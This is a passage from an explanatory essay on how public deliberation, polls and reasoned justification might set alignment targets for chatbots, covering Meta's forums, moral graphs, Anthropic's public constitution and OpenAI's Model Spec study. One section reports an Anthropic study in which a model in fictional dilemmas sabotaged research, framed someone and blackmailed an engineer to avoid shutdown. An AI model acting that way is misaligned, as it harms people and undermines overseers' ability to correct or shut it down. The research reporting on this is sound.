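The control group could help separate these explanations. If 25 in 100 controls also gave a different answer the second time, without any discussion, most of the switching among participants would probably be noise, and Fishkin would be right that the first answers were flimsy. If only 5 did, the first answers were fairly firm and deliberation changed them. Chang and colleagues give averages for the control group, most of which barely moved, but this fits either explanation. The organisers could easily count the individual switches,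 since they have both sets of answers from every control.

Some of the net change came from people who had no opinion to begin with. German support for making information chatbots consistent and predictable rose by 11.8 points, from 63% to 75%, while the "don't know" share fell by 11.4 points and opposition fell by less than one point. Deliberation seems to have helped undecided people make up their minds here and to have converted few opponents.

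A result that doesn't change after deliberation can also be informative. American support for allowing romantic relationships with chatbots was 37% both before and after a weekend of arguments on both sides. Stanford's team also counts such opinions as considered judgements, because the participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable, although the total could also have stayed the same because equal numbers of people switched in each direction.

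### Separate ratings or an agreed text

Taiwan held a deliberative poll on AI and false information on 23 March 2024. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* that the organisers texted 200,000 random people and received 1,760 valid replies. They selected participants to match the population in gender, age and region, and recruited some digital professionals separately. In the end, 447 people met online for an afternoon in 44 groups. About 88% of them had at least a college degree, so they didn't match the population in education.

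The questions were mostly about the duties of large online platforms and the government. Two of them directly concern how a model should answer. In these, 90% of participants wanted generative AI to use diverse sources, and 84% wanted it to rely mainly on internationally accredited information. Both figures had fallen by about three points.

Support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data changed the most, falling from 83% to 56%. Most of the other proposals also lost a few points but stayed above 80%, and the ministry concludes that deliberation made people more cautious. The ministry mentions no control group, so the small changes are hard to interpret, but a drop of 27.5 points in one afternoon is much harder to attribute to outside events.

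After deliberating, 85.3% of participants agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. Since the two figures add up to 171.5%, at least 71.5% of participants must have agreed with both proposals, although platforms and the government can hardly both bear the primary responsibility. Participants rated each proposal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

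A citizens' assembly would have had to settle the matter, because its members must agree on recommendations. They might have recommended that the government set standards for the platforms to meet. The two formats therefore give a model trainer different information.

A deliberative poll measures support for each proposal before and after deliberation, and shows how large the minority is. The trainer could turn each proposal with enough support into a principle, or write different rules for different countries. After deliberating in Meta's forum, for example, 65% of Brazilian participants but only 32% of Germans supported letting chatbots use people's online activity to personalise conversations. But the trainer has to reconcile any principles that conflict, and has no poll results for questions the organisers did not ask.

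An assembly produces a text that a developer could copy into a model's constitution with little rewriting. Members can add conditions and exceptions, or propose something that was not on the agenda. But a group that has to agree may settle on vague wording, and vague principles are hard to train on. A vote on the final text shows how many members accept the compromise, but not what each would have preferred. Some may have given way because the rest of the group wanted to finish. A confidential questionnaire puts less pressure on people to conform.

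Neither format produces the ranked pairs of answers that preference training usually uses. Someone at the company or another model still has to judge which of two answers better fits a rule such as "be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed".

### Later forums on AI agents

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024 about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as talking to them. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab, says that about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals, with a control group of around 1,000. Participants wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and to tell users when the agents detected emotional cues. They were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks on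 their own without making this clear to the user.

The summaries of this forum differ in emphasis. Meta concludes in *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the public in these countries broadly "supports a vision for personalized AI", provided it comes with transparency and user controls. According to CDDRL, participants preferred to actively choose what an agent remembers rather than rely on a default setting or a single request for permission. A developer who read only Meta's summary might build an agent that remembers everything unless the user switches this off, while one who read CDDRL's would have the agent ask first, and more than once.

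Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in the next forum, in November 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the US and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of assuming them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants did not want agents to guess these norms from a user's location or language. Stanford has announced a larger forum for 2026.

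Fishkin's lab also ran a deliberative poll on AI regulation in October 2025, with 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado. According to *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as jobs, healthcare and housing. The poll was therefore about what the law should require of companies, not how a chatbot should behave.

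It is unclear how much of this has reached a model. Meta says it uses the forums to inform its products and policies, but the only product change it names in its overview of them is a tool for muting people in virtual worlds, which followed an earlier forum on bullying. Its pages on the 2024 and 2025 forums list findings about agents but no resulting change to any agent. So far, the forums are better evidence of what a deliberative target might contain than of what happens when a developer trains a model on one.

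### A public that does not exist

The first objection to a deliberative target is that it describes a public that does not exist, because most people who use a chatbot have not spent a weekend discussing how it should behave. The second part of the objection is that a developer who follows this target overrules the actual public. Supporters of the method accept that the public it describes is hypothetical. *Considered Opinions* refers to a "hypothetical public", and in a 1991 book quoted by Democracy Journal, Fishkin described the method as a model of the opinions people would hold if they had "a more adequate chance" to study the issue.

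We sometimes let hypothetical choices count when people cannot say what they want, as when doctors ask what an unconscious patient would have wanted. But the public can say what it wants, and it is not obvious why the views we imagine it would hold after deliberation should have more authority than the ones it actually expresses.

Fishkin replies that a collective decision has to follow some majority, so the question is which one. If a jury voted before the trial and again at the end, nobody would convict on the first vote. The participants in a deliberative poll are real members of the public who really hold the opinions they leave with. Only the step from their opinions to everyone else's is hypothetical, and an ordinary poll also has to generalise from a sample.

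This is a good reason to treat the second answer as better evidence of what people would want on reflection, but a less convincing reason to give it authority. A jury's verdict is binding because the law gives juries that power, and nobody gave Meta's participants the power to decide for other users. Ordinary polls don't have that power either, so the objection does not automatically favour the first answer. Still, users can at least recognise a target based on ordinary opinion as their own.

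The comparison with a jury also assumes that the event resembles a fair trial. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum and had a commercial interest in the subject, although an outside advisory committee vetted the briefing materials. Another organiser might have picked different experts or stressed different arguments. If two well-run events on the same question ended with opposite majorities, there would be no single answer to what the public would think under good conditions. Organisers could test for this by having two independent teams run events with the same questionnaire but write their own briefings.

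The objection matters only where participants' answers before and after deliberation conflict, and often they don't. In all four countries of the 2023 forum, at least two thirds of participants wanted chatbots to keep to friendly companionship and avoid romance, both before and after deliberating. A developer could adopt that rule without deciding which set of answers to follow. It would have to decide for undisclosed memory, which more Americans and Spaniards favoured than opposed before deliberating, but more opposed than favoured afterwards.

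## The case for judging the reasons given

A deliberative poll produces percentages, as an ordinary poll does. After a weekend of discussion, 52% of the Americans in Meta's 2023 forum opposed chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user, but the questionnaire didn't record why. Under the justification standard, a majority, however large or well informed, may impose a rule on the people it outvotes only if it can give them reasons they could accept.

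### What the outvoted are owed

The idea has roots in German and American philosophy, which Flechtner (2025) summarises in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*. Jürgen Habermas held that democratic decisions get their legitimacy from citizens arguing rationally under fair conditions, free from coercion. He thought such argument should aim at consensus. John Rawls asked for less than consensus, because he expected reasonable disagreement to last. *Artificial Persons* (2026) explains that, because he saw political decisions as a use of coercive power by citizens over one another, he gave them a "duty of civility" to defend their political positions by appealing to shared principles of justice and not to their own private doctrines. Joshua Cohen, who built on Rawls, wrote that collective power needs the backing of "free public reasoning among equals". He also thought that deliberation produces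 better decisions, which is a separate argument for it.

Suppose 70% of the public want chatbots to refuse to answer questions about contraception because their religion forbids it. An atheist cannot accept that premise, so the rule fails Rawls's test. Now suppose the same 70% instead argue for the rule on the grounds that chatbots often get medical details wrong. The atheist may doubt this, or think that a warning would be enough, but can see why it counts in favour of the rule. Public support is the same in both cases, but only the second reason passes the test.

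Rawls was writing about states, and a chatbot cannot imprison anyone. But Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has argued for extending Rawls's theory to some AI systems. In a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he wrote that systems used within society's main institutions must meet "a certain standard of public justification". Software that recommends who gets parole is a clear case. A chatbot that competes with several others is a less clear one, since anyone who dislikes its rules can use another. But switching helps little if all the leading chatbots follow similar rules. It also doesn't protect anyone from the effect a chatbot has on other people's votes.

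In his earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel warned that building a single moral doctrine into a powerful technology could lead to domination, even if the doctrine were true. He considered human rights as an alternative, because people from many traditions already endorse them for different reasons. Another option he considered was Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. He thinks people behind the veil would want AI to be safe, would probably want some human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

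However, agreement on principles can be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them. Almost anyone can accept "be fair" because it settles so little. A target's acceptability therefore means little unless the target is specific enough for someone to object to it.

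In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling object to developers' common aim of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that it gives too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that it leaves out the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects. They think the right target is whatever principles a fair process produces. Much then depends on what counts as fair. Drawing lots is fair in one sense, but it doesn't give the losing side any reason to think the winning principle is a good one.

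*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a stricter version, in which developers must justify an AI system's goals to each person with a stake in them, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The size of the majority then doesn't matter. Even if most users found undisclosed memory convenient, one person whose chatbot brought up an old illness in front of a colleague might still have a decisive complaint. In response to the worry that people will never agree on anything, the paper argues that they don't need a common ranking of every possible outcome, and that agreeing on norms for particular situations should be far easier.

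Writing down a developer's principles does not guarantee any of this. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine crowdsourcing, preference training and written constitutions, and conclude that none of them can justify a morally controversial answer to people who reasonably disagree with it.

### Cases nobody foresaw

The practical argument for collecting reasons should also appeal to developers with no interest in Rawls. A survey result covers only the question asked, but a chatbot will be used in many situations that no survey mentioned.

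Some of the 52% who opposed undisclosed memory may have worried about secrets resurfacing, and others about the company profiting from their data. The figure is consistent with either concern, but the two can lead to different conclusions about what a chatbot should do. For example, a couple might share an account, both knowing that the chatbot remembers past conversations. One of them asks what to buy the other as a present, and the chatbot remembers that the other has been looking for a divorce lawyer. It should keep quiet about this if the concern was secrets, but the case raises no problem if the concern was profit.

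*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) compares a model's training data to the precedents that a court follows. Past decisions often support several possible rules for a new case, so judges publish their reasons, and later judges use them to work out how far a decision extends. Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that making rules for the future is hard because we don't know what facts will arise and haven't fully decided what we want.

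Bell and colleagues used people's written reasons to build a constitution. A language model rewrote each annotator's explanation as a general principle. Software grouped similar principles, the model summarised each group, and the summaries that best predicted annotators' choices went into the constitution. Survey participants strongly preferred this constitution to one that a model had inferred from choices alone. But Bell and colleagues also added principles based on what PRISM participants said they wanted from AI in general, so the written reasons may not fully explain this preference. The two constitutions also made little difference to the trained models' benchmark scores.

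Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has tested more directly whether reasons help a model in unfamiliar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known problem with Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional dilemmas, the model sometimes sabotaged research, framed someone for a crime or blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained copies of the model on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

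| Examples used in training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI does the right thing in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| AI does the right thing and discusses its ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI in the second and third rows behaved well in every example, so the difference lies in what it wrote about its choice. Kutasov and colleagues produced the fuller answers by giving the model extra instructions about ethics, which they removed before training. In the last row's examples, the AI never faces a dilemma itself and only gives advice, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas much like the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

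Reasons may not explain the whole effect. The extra instructions that worked best also told the model to be open, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the fuller answers contained more promises of good behaviour and more argument. A cleaner experiment would keep the promises and delete only the explanations. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

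The reasons were also Anthropic's own. Claude wrote the advice and then revised it to fit its constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and no member of the public took part. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model can carry reasons over to new cases, but it doesn't show whether those reasons are acceptable to anyone else. A developer could try the same experiment with public reasons, such as the criteria that ordinary people wrote for OpenAI's CoVal dataset. That might be harder, because the public's reasons often conflict, while one company can make its reasons consistent.

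### Scoring what people say

If reasons matter, somebody has to assess them. The best-known instrument is the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists published in 2003 and first used on parliamentary debates. Trained coders read a transcript and score the speeches on five dimensions derived from Habermas's theory:

- participation, or whether the speaker could talk without interruption;
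- level of justification, or how fully the speaker connects reasons to a conclusion;
- content of justification, or whether the reasons concern the common good or only one group;
- respect for other people and their arguments;
- constructive politics, or whether the speaker looks for a proposal that others could support.

"Chatbots should stay out of politics" would get the lowest mark for justification because it gives no reason. Adding "because one company's product could sway millions of voters" would raise that mark. The longer statement would also do well on content, since the danger it describes affects everyone.

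The index is informative, but a discussion can score well without changing how anyone thinks. Participants can take turns, give reasons and thank each other, and still leave with views as muddled as before. Flechtner (2026) writes in *The Deliberative Deficit* that such measures capture "how agents talk, not whether they reason together".

### Comparing considerations with choices

The Deliberative Reason Index, which the political scientists Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri introduced in 2022, is based on survey answers, not the transcript. Before and after deliberating, participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a handful of policies. Researchers then compare every pair of participants. The more similarly two people see the issue, the more similar their policy preferences should be.

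Suppose Ines and Tom rank four policies for a chatbot's political opinions.

| Policy | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Never give an opinion | 1 | 4 |
| Give one only if asked | 2 | 1 |
| Always add the opposing case | 3 | 2 |
| Give opinions freely | 4 | 3 |

The index uses the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With *d* for the difference between their two ranks for a policy and *n* for the number of policies,

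correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The differences are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so their squares add up to 12 and the correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. Suppose Ines's and Tom's ratings of the considerations have a correlation of 0.8. They then agree about nearly everything that bears on the question but disagree about what to do.

Researchers plot each pair as a point, with agreement on considerations along the horizontal axis and agreement on policies along the vertical one. Perfectly consistent pairs lie on the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. Ines and Tom are at (0.8, −0.2), so their distance from the line is

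(0.8 − (−0.2)) / √2 = 1.0 / √2 ≈ 0.71

For a whole group, Flechtner gives the formula

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between a pair's two correlations)

If the average gap were 0.25, the group would score 0.5. A group with no gaps would score 1.

The index rewards what deliberation researchers call meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how the considerations bear on the choice, rather than agreement. Two people at (−0.6, −0.6) disagree about both the considerations and the policies, yet they lie exactly on the line. The index therefore suits a standard that assumes disagreement will continue. Flechtner reports that researchers have used it on 19 deliberations of roughly citizens'-assembly size, on topics such as climate policy and bioethics, and that the score reliably rises when deliberation succeeds.

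A score for how well participants' reasons match their choices measures only part of reasoned justification. A group who all despised the same minority, and all chose policies to match, would get an excellent score, so a high score doesn't show that anyone outside the group could accept their reasons. A low score means that participants' reasons don't explain their choices, which should make a developer wary of training a model on those reasons.

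### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues designed an alignment target called a moral graph, which is made of considerations and comparisons between them. To build one, they recruited 500 Americans who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

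A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what it should consider when answering. The aim was to move beyond slogans and identify values, which Klingefjord and colleagues define as the things a person pays attention to in a choice because they matter in themselves. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second point reflects a value. If a participant began with "Abortion is murder", the chatbot might ask what good the rule protects or about a time when the participant had lived by it. It then summarized the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit.

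Participants then compared cards. Each read three short stories, written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another and explains what they have learned. The participant then said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second, marking the second as wiser in that kind of situation.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. It passes support from each value to the values people judged wiser. If people think that value A is wiser than B, and that D is wiser than A, then D benefits from both judgements. A simple vote count would credit D with only the second.

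The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and about 100 arrows. Some of the results were impressive for such divisive questions:

- 97% of participants arrived at a values card.
- 89% felt well represented by the process.
- 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, after seeing one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise.
- 75% said they had gained respect for other participants.

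Using similar samples, Klingefjord and colleagues also repeated the method behind *Collective Constitutional AI*, in which people vote on each other's statements. The moral graph got better ratings on every legitimacy question they compared.

The researchers particularly wanted to know whether the graph would identify expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts were. In 60 of the conversations, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in about 13 of them (22%). As more participants' judgements came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank order, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. This is how a standard based on reasons should work, with a few people's insight prevailing because others recognise it, though the example covers only one value on one question.

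The stories are the weakest part of the design. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using real people's accounts instead. A simpler check would be to show half the participants a story in which the character moves between the same two values in the opposite direction. If a majority again said the character had become wiser, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's storytelling rather than the participants' judgement.

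High approval is also not the same as reasoned justification. Participants called the outcome fair, which is some evidence that they could accept it, but nobody asked them to answer an opponent's argument. Klingefjord and colleagues left model training for later work, so their study does not show how a chatbot built on the graph would behave.

### Whose way of speaking counts

The political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Young made probably the most damaging objection to this standard. Even if everyone gets the same time to speak, which they often don't, some people have had far more practice at turning their views into arguments. If assessors look for premises and conclusions, educated people will seem to have better reasons. Sanders and Young wanted deliberation to make room for storytelling and rhetoric as well. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei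 and Pentland (2026) make the related point that town halls and public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over shift workers and non-native speakers.

Suppose a participant says, "When my father was dying, the chatbot kept telling him to see a doctor. He'd seen eleven." A coder using the Discourse Quality Index might score this low on justification because the participant never states a conclusion. Yet it contains a strong reason against requiring chatbots to always refer medical questions to professionals.

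Defenders of the standard can reply that this is a fault in the scoring. A reason can be acceptable without being phrased as an argument, and a good interviewer could draw it out. Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot did this by asking for personal stories, and the 97% completion rate suggests that few participants got stuck. How well participants felt the final values expressed what they cared about was also unrelated to how ideological their opening messages were. The Deliberative Reason Index uses only ratings and rankings, so it doesn't require eloquence either.

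This answers only part of the complaint, because the 97% were people who had signed up for online studies and were comfortable typing to a chatbot. The help also has a drawback, since GPT-4 drafted the cards and participants could only edit its drafts. The card title "Informed Autonomy" sounds more academic than most people's speech, and someone unsure of their own words may be the least likely to correct it.

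### The assessor's own values

All these instruments leave important decisions to whoever runs them. A coder, for example, has to decide whether an appeal to tradition concerns the common good. The same problem is central to Rawls's theory, which requires reasons that *reasonable* people could accept, so somebody has to decide who is reasonable. If everyone who rejects liberal principles is counted as unreasonable, those principles will pass because their opponents have been excluded.

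The Deliberative Reason Index seems to avoid this, since nobody has to judge which conclusions are good. But researchers choose the considerations, traditionally by interviewing people and reading media coverage. Perhaps Tom ranked silence last because he thinks refusing to answer is rude. If the list contains no statement about rudeness, he will look inconsistent only because his reason is missing. Flechtner's thesis acknowledges the risk of bias and tries to reduce it by having a language model draft statements from a large collection of news articles. This widens the range of sources, but it also lets journalists and the model influence which considerations count.

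Fidelity and deliberation have the same problem, because whoever writes the survey questions and briefing materials can influence the results. The important thing is that outsiders can detect this influence. People from opposing camps could each write half of the considerations, and researchers could check whether the score changes much when they drop one half. Coders with different politics could score the same transcript separately. If their scores differed consistently, the developer would know not to rely on them. Such checks can show when an assessor's politics are driving the result, though they cannot make the assessor neutral.

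### Good reasons for anything

People are good at defending what they already believe. Enríquez and colleagues describe the effects of motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting evidence that supports one's existing beliefs and discounting the rest. A participant who simply dislikes opinionated chatbots can use the argument about swaying millions of voters even if they don't care about voters.

Language models make this easier still. Flechtner analysed 1,980 discussions in which five AI agents debated topics from real citizens' assemblies, using 11 configurations of leading models. The agents' discussions were about as good as human ones by procedural measures, but their Deliberative Reason Index rose only slightly, and mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. The agents started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, and their views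 diverged during discussion, whereas people's views usually converge. Anyone who judged these discussions by procedural measures alone would have overrated them.

One reply is that a speaker's motives are irrelevant, because if the argument about voters is sound, opponents can accept it as relevant no matter who makes it or why. This reply works for legitimacy, but not for the practical argument about unforeseen cases. If people's stated reasons don't drive their preferences, a model that applies those reasons to a new situation will get the answer wrong by those people's own standards.

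The Deliberative Reason Index is of limited help in detecting private rationalisation, because someone who picks a policy first and then endorses every consideration that favours it will look perfectly consistent. Flechtner reports that the index is robust to group conformity and expert framing, but those are different problems.

A better test is to change the case and see whether the reason still holds. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls for AI systems that can "give reasons that survive changes in framing and identity". Suppose someone says that a chatbot should not criticise a left-wing politician during a campaign because it might sway voters. An interviewer could ask the same person about a right-wing politician. If the answer changes, the concern about voters was at most part of the reason. Bell and colleagues use a related check. Their method draws principles from annotators' written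 reasons and keeps the ones that best predict what the annotators chose.

Tests like these can rule out bad reasons, but on some questions both sides will have reasons that pass. One person may think a chatbot should encourage the pregnant girl to decide for herself, and another that it should point her towards older relatives. Both may be sincere, consistent and able to understand each other. Klingefjord and colleagues found few of these deadlocks. They left a conflict between two values unresolved in about 4% of cases, and in one small part of the graph the judgements formed a cycle, so no value ranked highest. For conflicts that no further value can reconcile, they suggest training separate models for different users or holding a vote.

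## What AI developers have asked the public

Anthropic was probably the first developer to train a language model on principles that members of the public had voted for. It ran the project, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. In 2025 OpenAI asked people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers, and in January 2026 it released the participants' criteria for a good answer. Meta had participants in its Community Forums discuss issues with one another, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did in these projects.

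### A vote on principles

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match them by race because they depended on the company's demographic data.

Huang and colleagues also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, by asking whether they had read news about it or discussed it with family and friends. A pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The researchers assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. Even if the remaining 42% had halved by the time of the vote, the filter would have excluded about a fifth of the adults the panel was supposed to represent. One reason to leave them out is that someone who has never heard of a chatbot can only guess how one should behave.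 A deliberative poll would have included these people and briefed them.

Participants voted on a website called Polis, where people respond to one another's statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers wrote the first 21 statements. After voting on 30 statements, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

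The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because changing a model's principles would not enable it to report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent with email access could report a crime today, and the vote does not show whether the public thinks it should.

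### Group-aware consensus

Participants agreed with most of the remaining statements, so Huang and colleagues needed a rule for choosing among them. Under a simple majority vote, a large camp can outvote a small one every time. They used group-aware consensus (GAC) instead. Software first sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and in this case it found two. A statement's score is the product of its agreement rates in the groups:

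GAC = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree) × …

A statement scores 1 if everyone agrees with it, and 0 if any group unanimously withholds its agreement.

Suppose one group contains 80% of the voters and the other 20%, and they vote on two rules.

| Rule | Support in larger group | Support in smaller group | Support overall | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.36 |
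| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

Rule A is more popular, but rule B has the higher score. The formula doesn't include the sizes of the groups, so a vote in the smaller group has more influence. Gaining the support of another 2% of all voters would raise rule A's score to 0.45 if those voters were all in the smaller group, but only to 0.37 if they were all in the larger one.

GAC conflicts with the fidelity standard, which gives every voter equal weight. It is closer to the justification standard, because a rule needs some support from the people who would otherwise lose the vote. But it counts only who agrees, not why. Two groups might both want a chatbot to avoid politics, one because it thinks the chatbot is too left-wing and the other because it thinks it is too right-wing.

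The groups come from voting patterns, not demographics, so a demographic minority gets extra protection only if its members vote differently enough to form their own group. With just two groups, people with disabilities were probably spread across both. The number of groups also affects the scores. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups but 0.51 with three, so a fixed cut-off becomes harder to reach as the software finds more groups.

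Huang and colleagues accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude. They hoped a similar length would make training more likely to succeed. The resulting cut-off was 0.723. A statement could reach it with 85% support in both groups, or with support from everyone in one group and just over 72% of the other. Rules A and B would both have fallen well short of it. After merging similar statements, the researchers reworded each one as an instruction for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

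A high cut-off favours statements that are hard to object to. On the typical statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides. But most of these principles were general, and the researchers note that people could still disagree about how to apply them. The constitution also doesn't settle what a model should do when respect and honesty conflict.

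The project did little to help participants form a considered view. They could read instructions, an FAQ page and one another's statements, but they could not question experts or take part in discussions. They also saw no examples of how a model might behave under a given principle. Huang and colleagues recommend adding discussion and examples in future.

### How the vote changed the model

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's principles and the other used Anthropic's own, which drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also mostly described good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid.

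The models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a test of social bias, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

Santurkar and colleagues had developed a survey-based measure of how closely a model's answers match the public's. Surprisingly, the model trained on the public's principles matched the public's political opinions slightly less well, scoring two to three points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, after participants had asked for an unbiased chatbot.

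A model can follow the public's wishes without sharing the public's opinions. People who support rent control, for example, may still want a chatbot to stay neutral about it. For an alignment target, opinion fidelity should therefore concern what people think a model should do. A developer who trained a model to echo people's politics could end up overriding their wishes about how it should behave.

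Human raters also compared the models in conversation and found little difference in helpfulness. On a second measure the models scored 0 and 22, which was only just a statistically significant difference. But this measure is labeled "harmlessness" in the paper's text and "harmfulness" in its table, so it is unclear which model did better.

Some answers did differ noticeably. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The researchers chose their prompts to bring out such contrasts, so the examples don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues also couldn't directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

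At least one of the public's ideas reached a product. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had used this project to add a principle about respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution. That principle was a small part of the 75-clause public constitution, and Anthropic's staff chose it.

### Comparing public preferences with OpenAI's rules

OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to its rulebook, the Model Spec, but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

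For its collective alignment study of August 2025, OpenAI showed people answers instead of asking them for principles. Participants could therefore see what a rule would mean in practice, which Anthropic's voters could not. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion, and ranked four answers to each prompt. Three of the answers reflected different views of how a chatbot should respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

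The 1,000 or so participants weren't matched to the population of the world or of any one country, so it is hard to say which population they represented. About a third lived in the US, which has roughly 4% of the world's people, and everyone had to be able to read English. OpenAI calls the group diverse but acknowledges that it was small and that the entry requirements introduced bias.

To compare participants' rankings with the Model Spec, which they had never read, OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time, and agreement was especially high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

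The 80% figure is encouraging for OpenAI but difficult to interpret. If it refers to pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. It would help to know how often two participants agreed with each other, since no single ranking can match people who disagree. The figure also measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI had trained that model on human preference data, so it may have favoured popular answers even where the Spec was vague. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says a different model could rank the answers differently.

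### From disagreements to amendments

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed amendments. In the first, a language model looked for patterns in people's rankings and explanations, suggested changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the Ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. But reading every response by hand becomes impractical as more people take part.

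OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so they never confirmed that the proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI also worries that people may not see such an automated process as legitimate, because its steps are hard to follow.

One change OpenAI adopted concerns political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the revised rule allows content written for a broad audience about any topic, politician or party, provided that it doesn't exploit particular people's characteristics to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted chatbots to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI put this off until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update*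 (2025) gives the same account of what the company adopted and declined.

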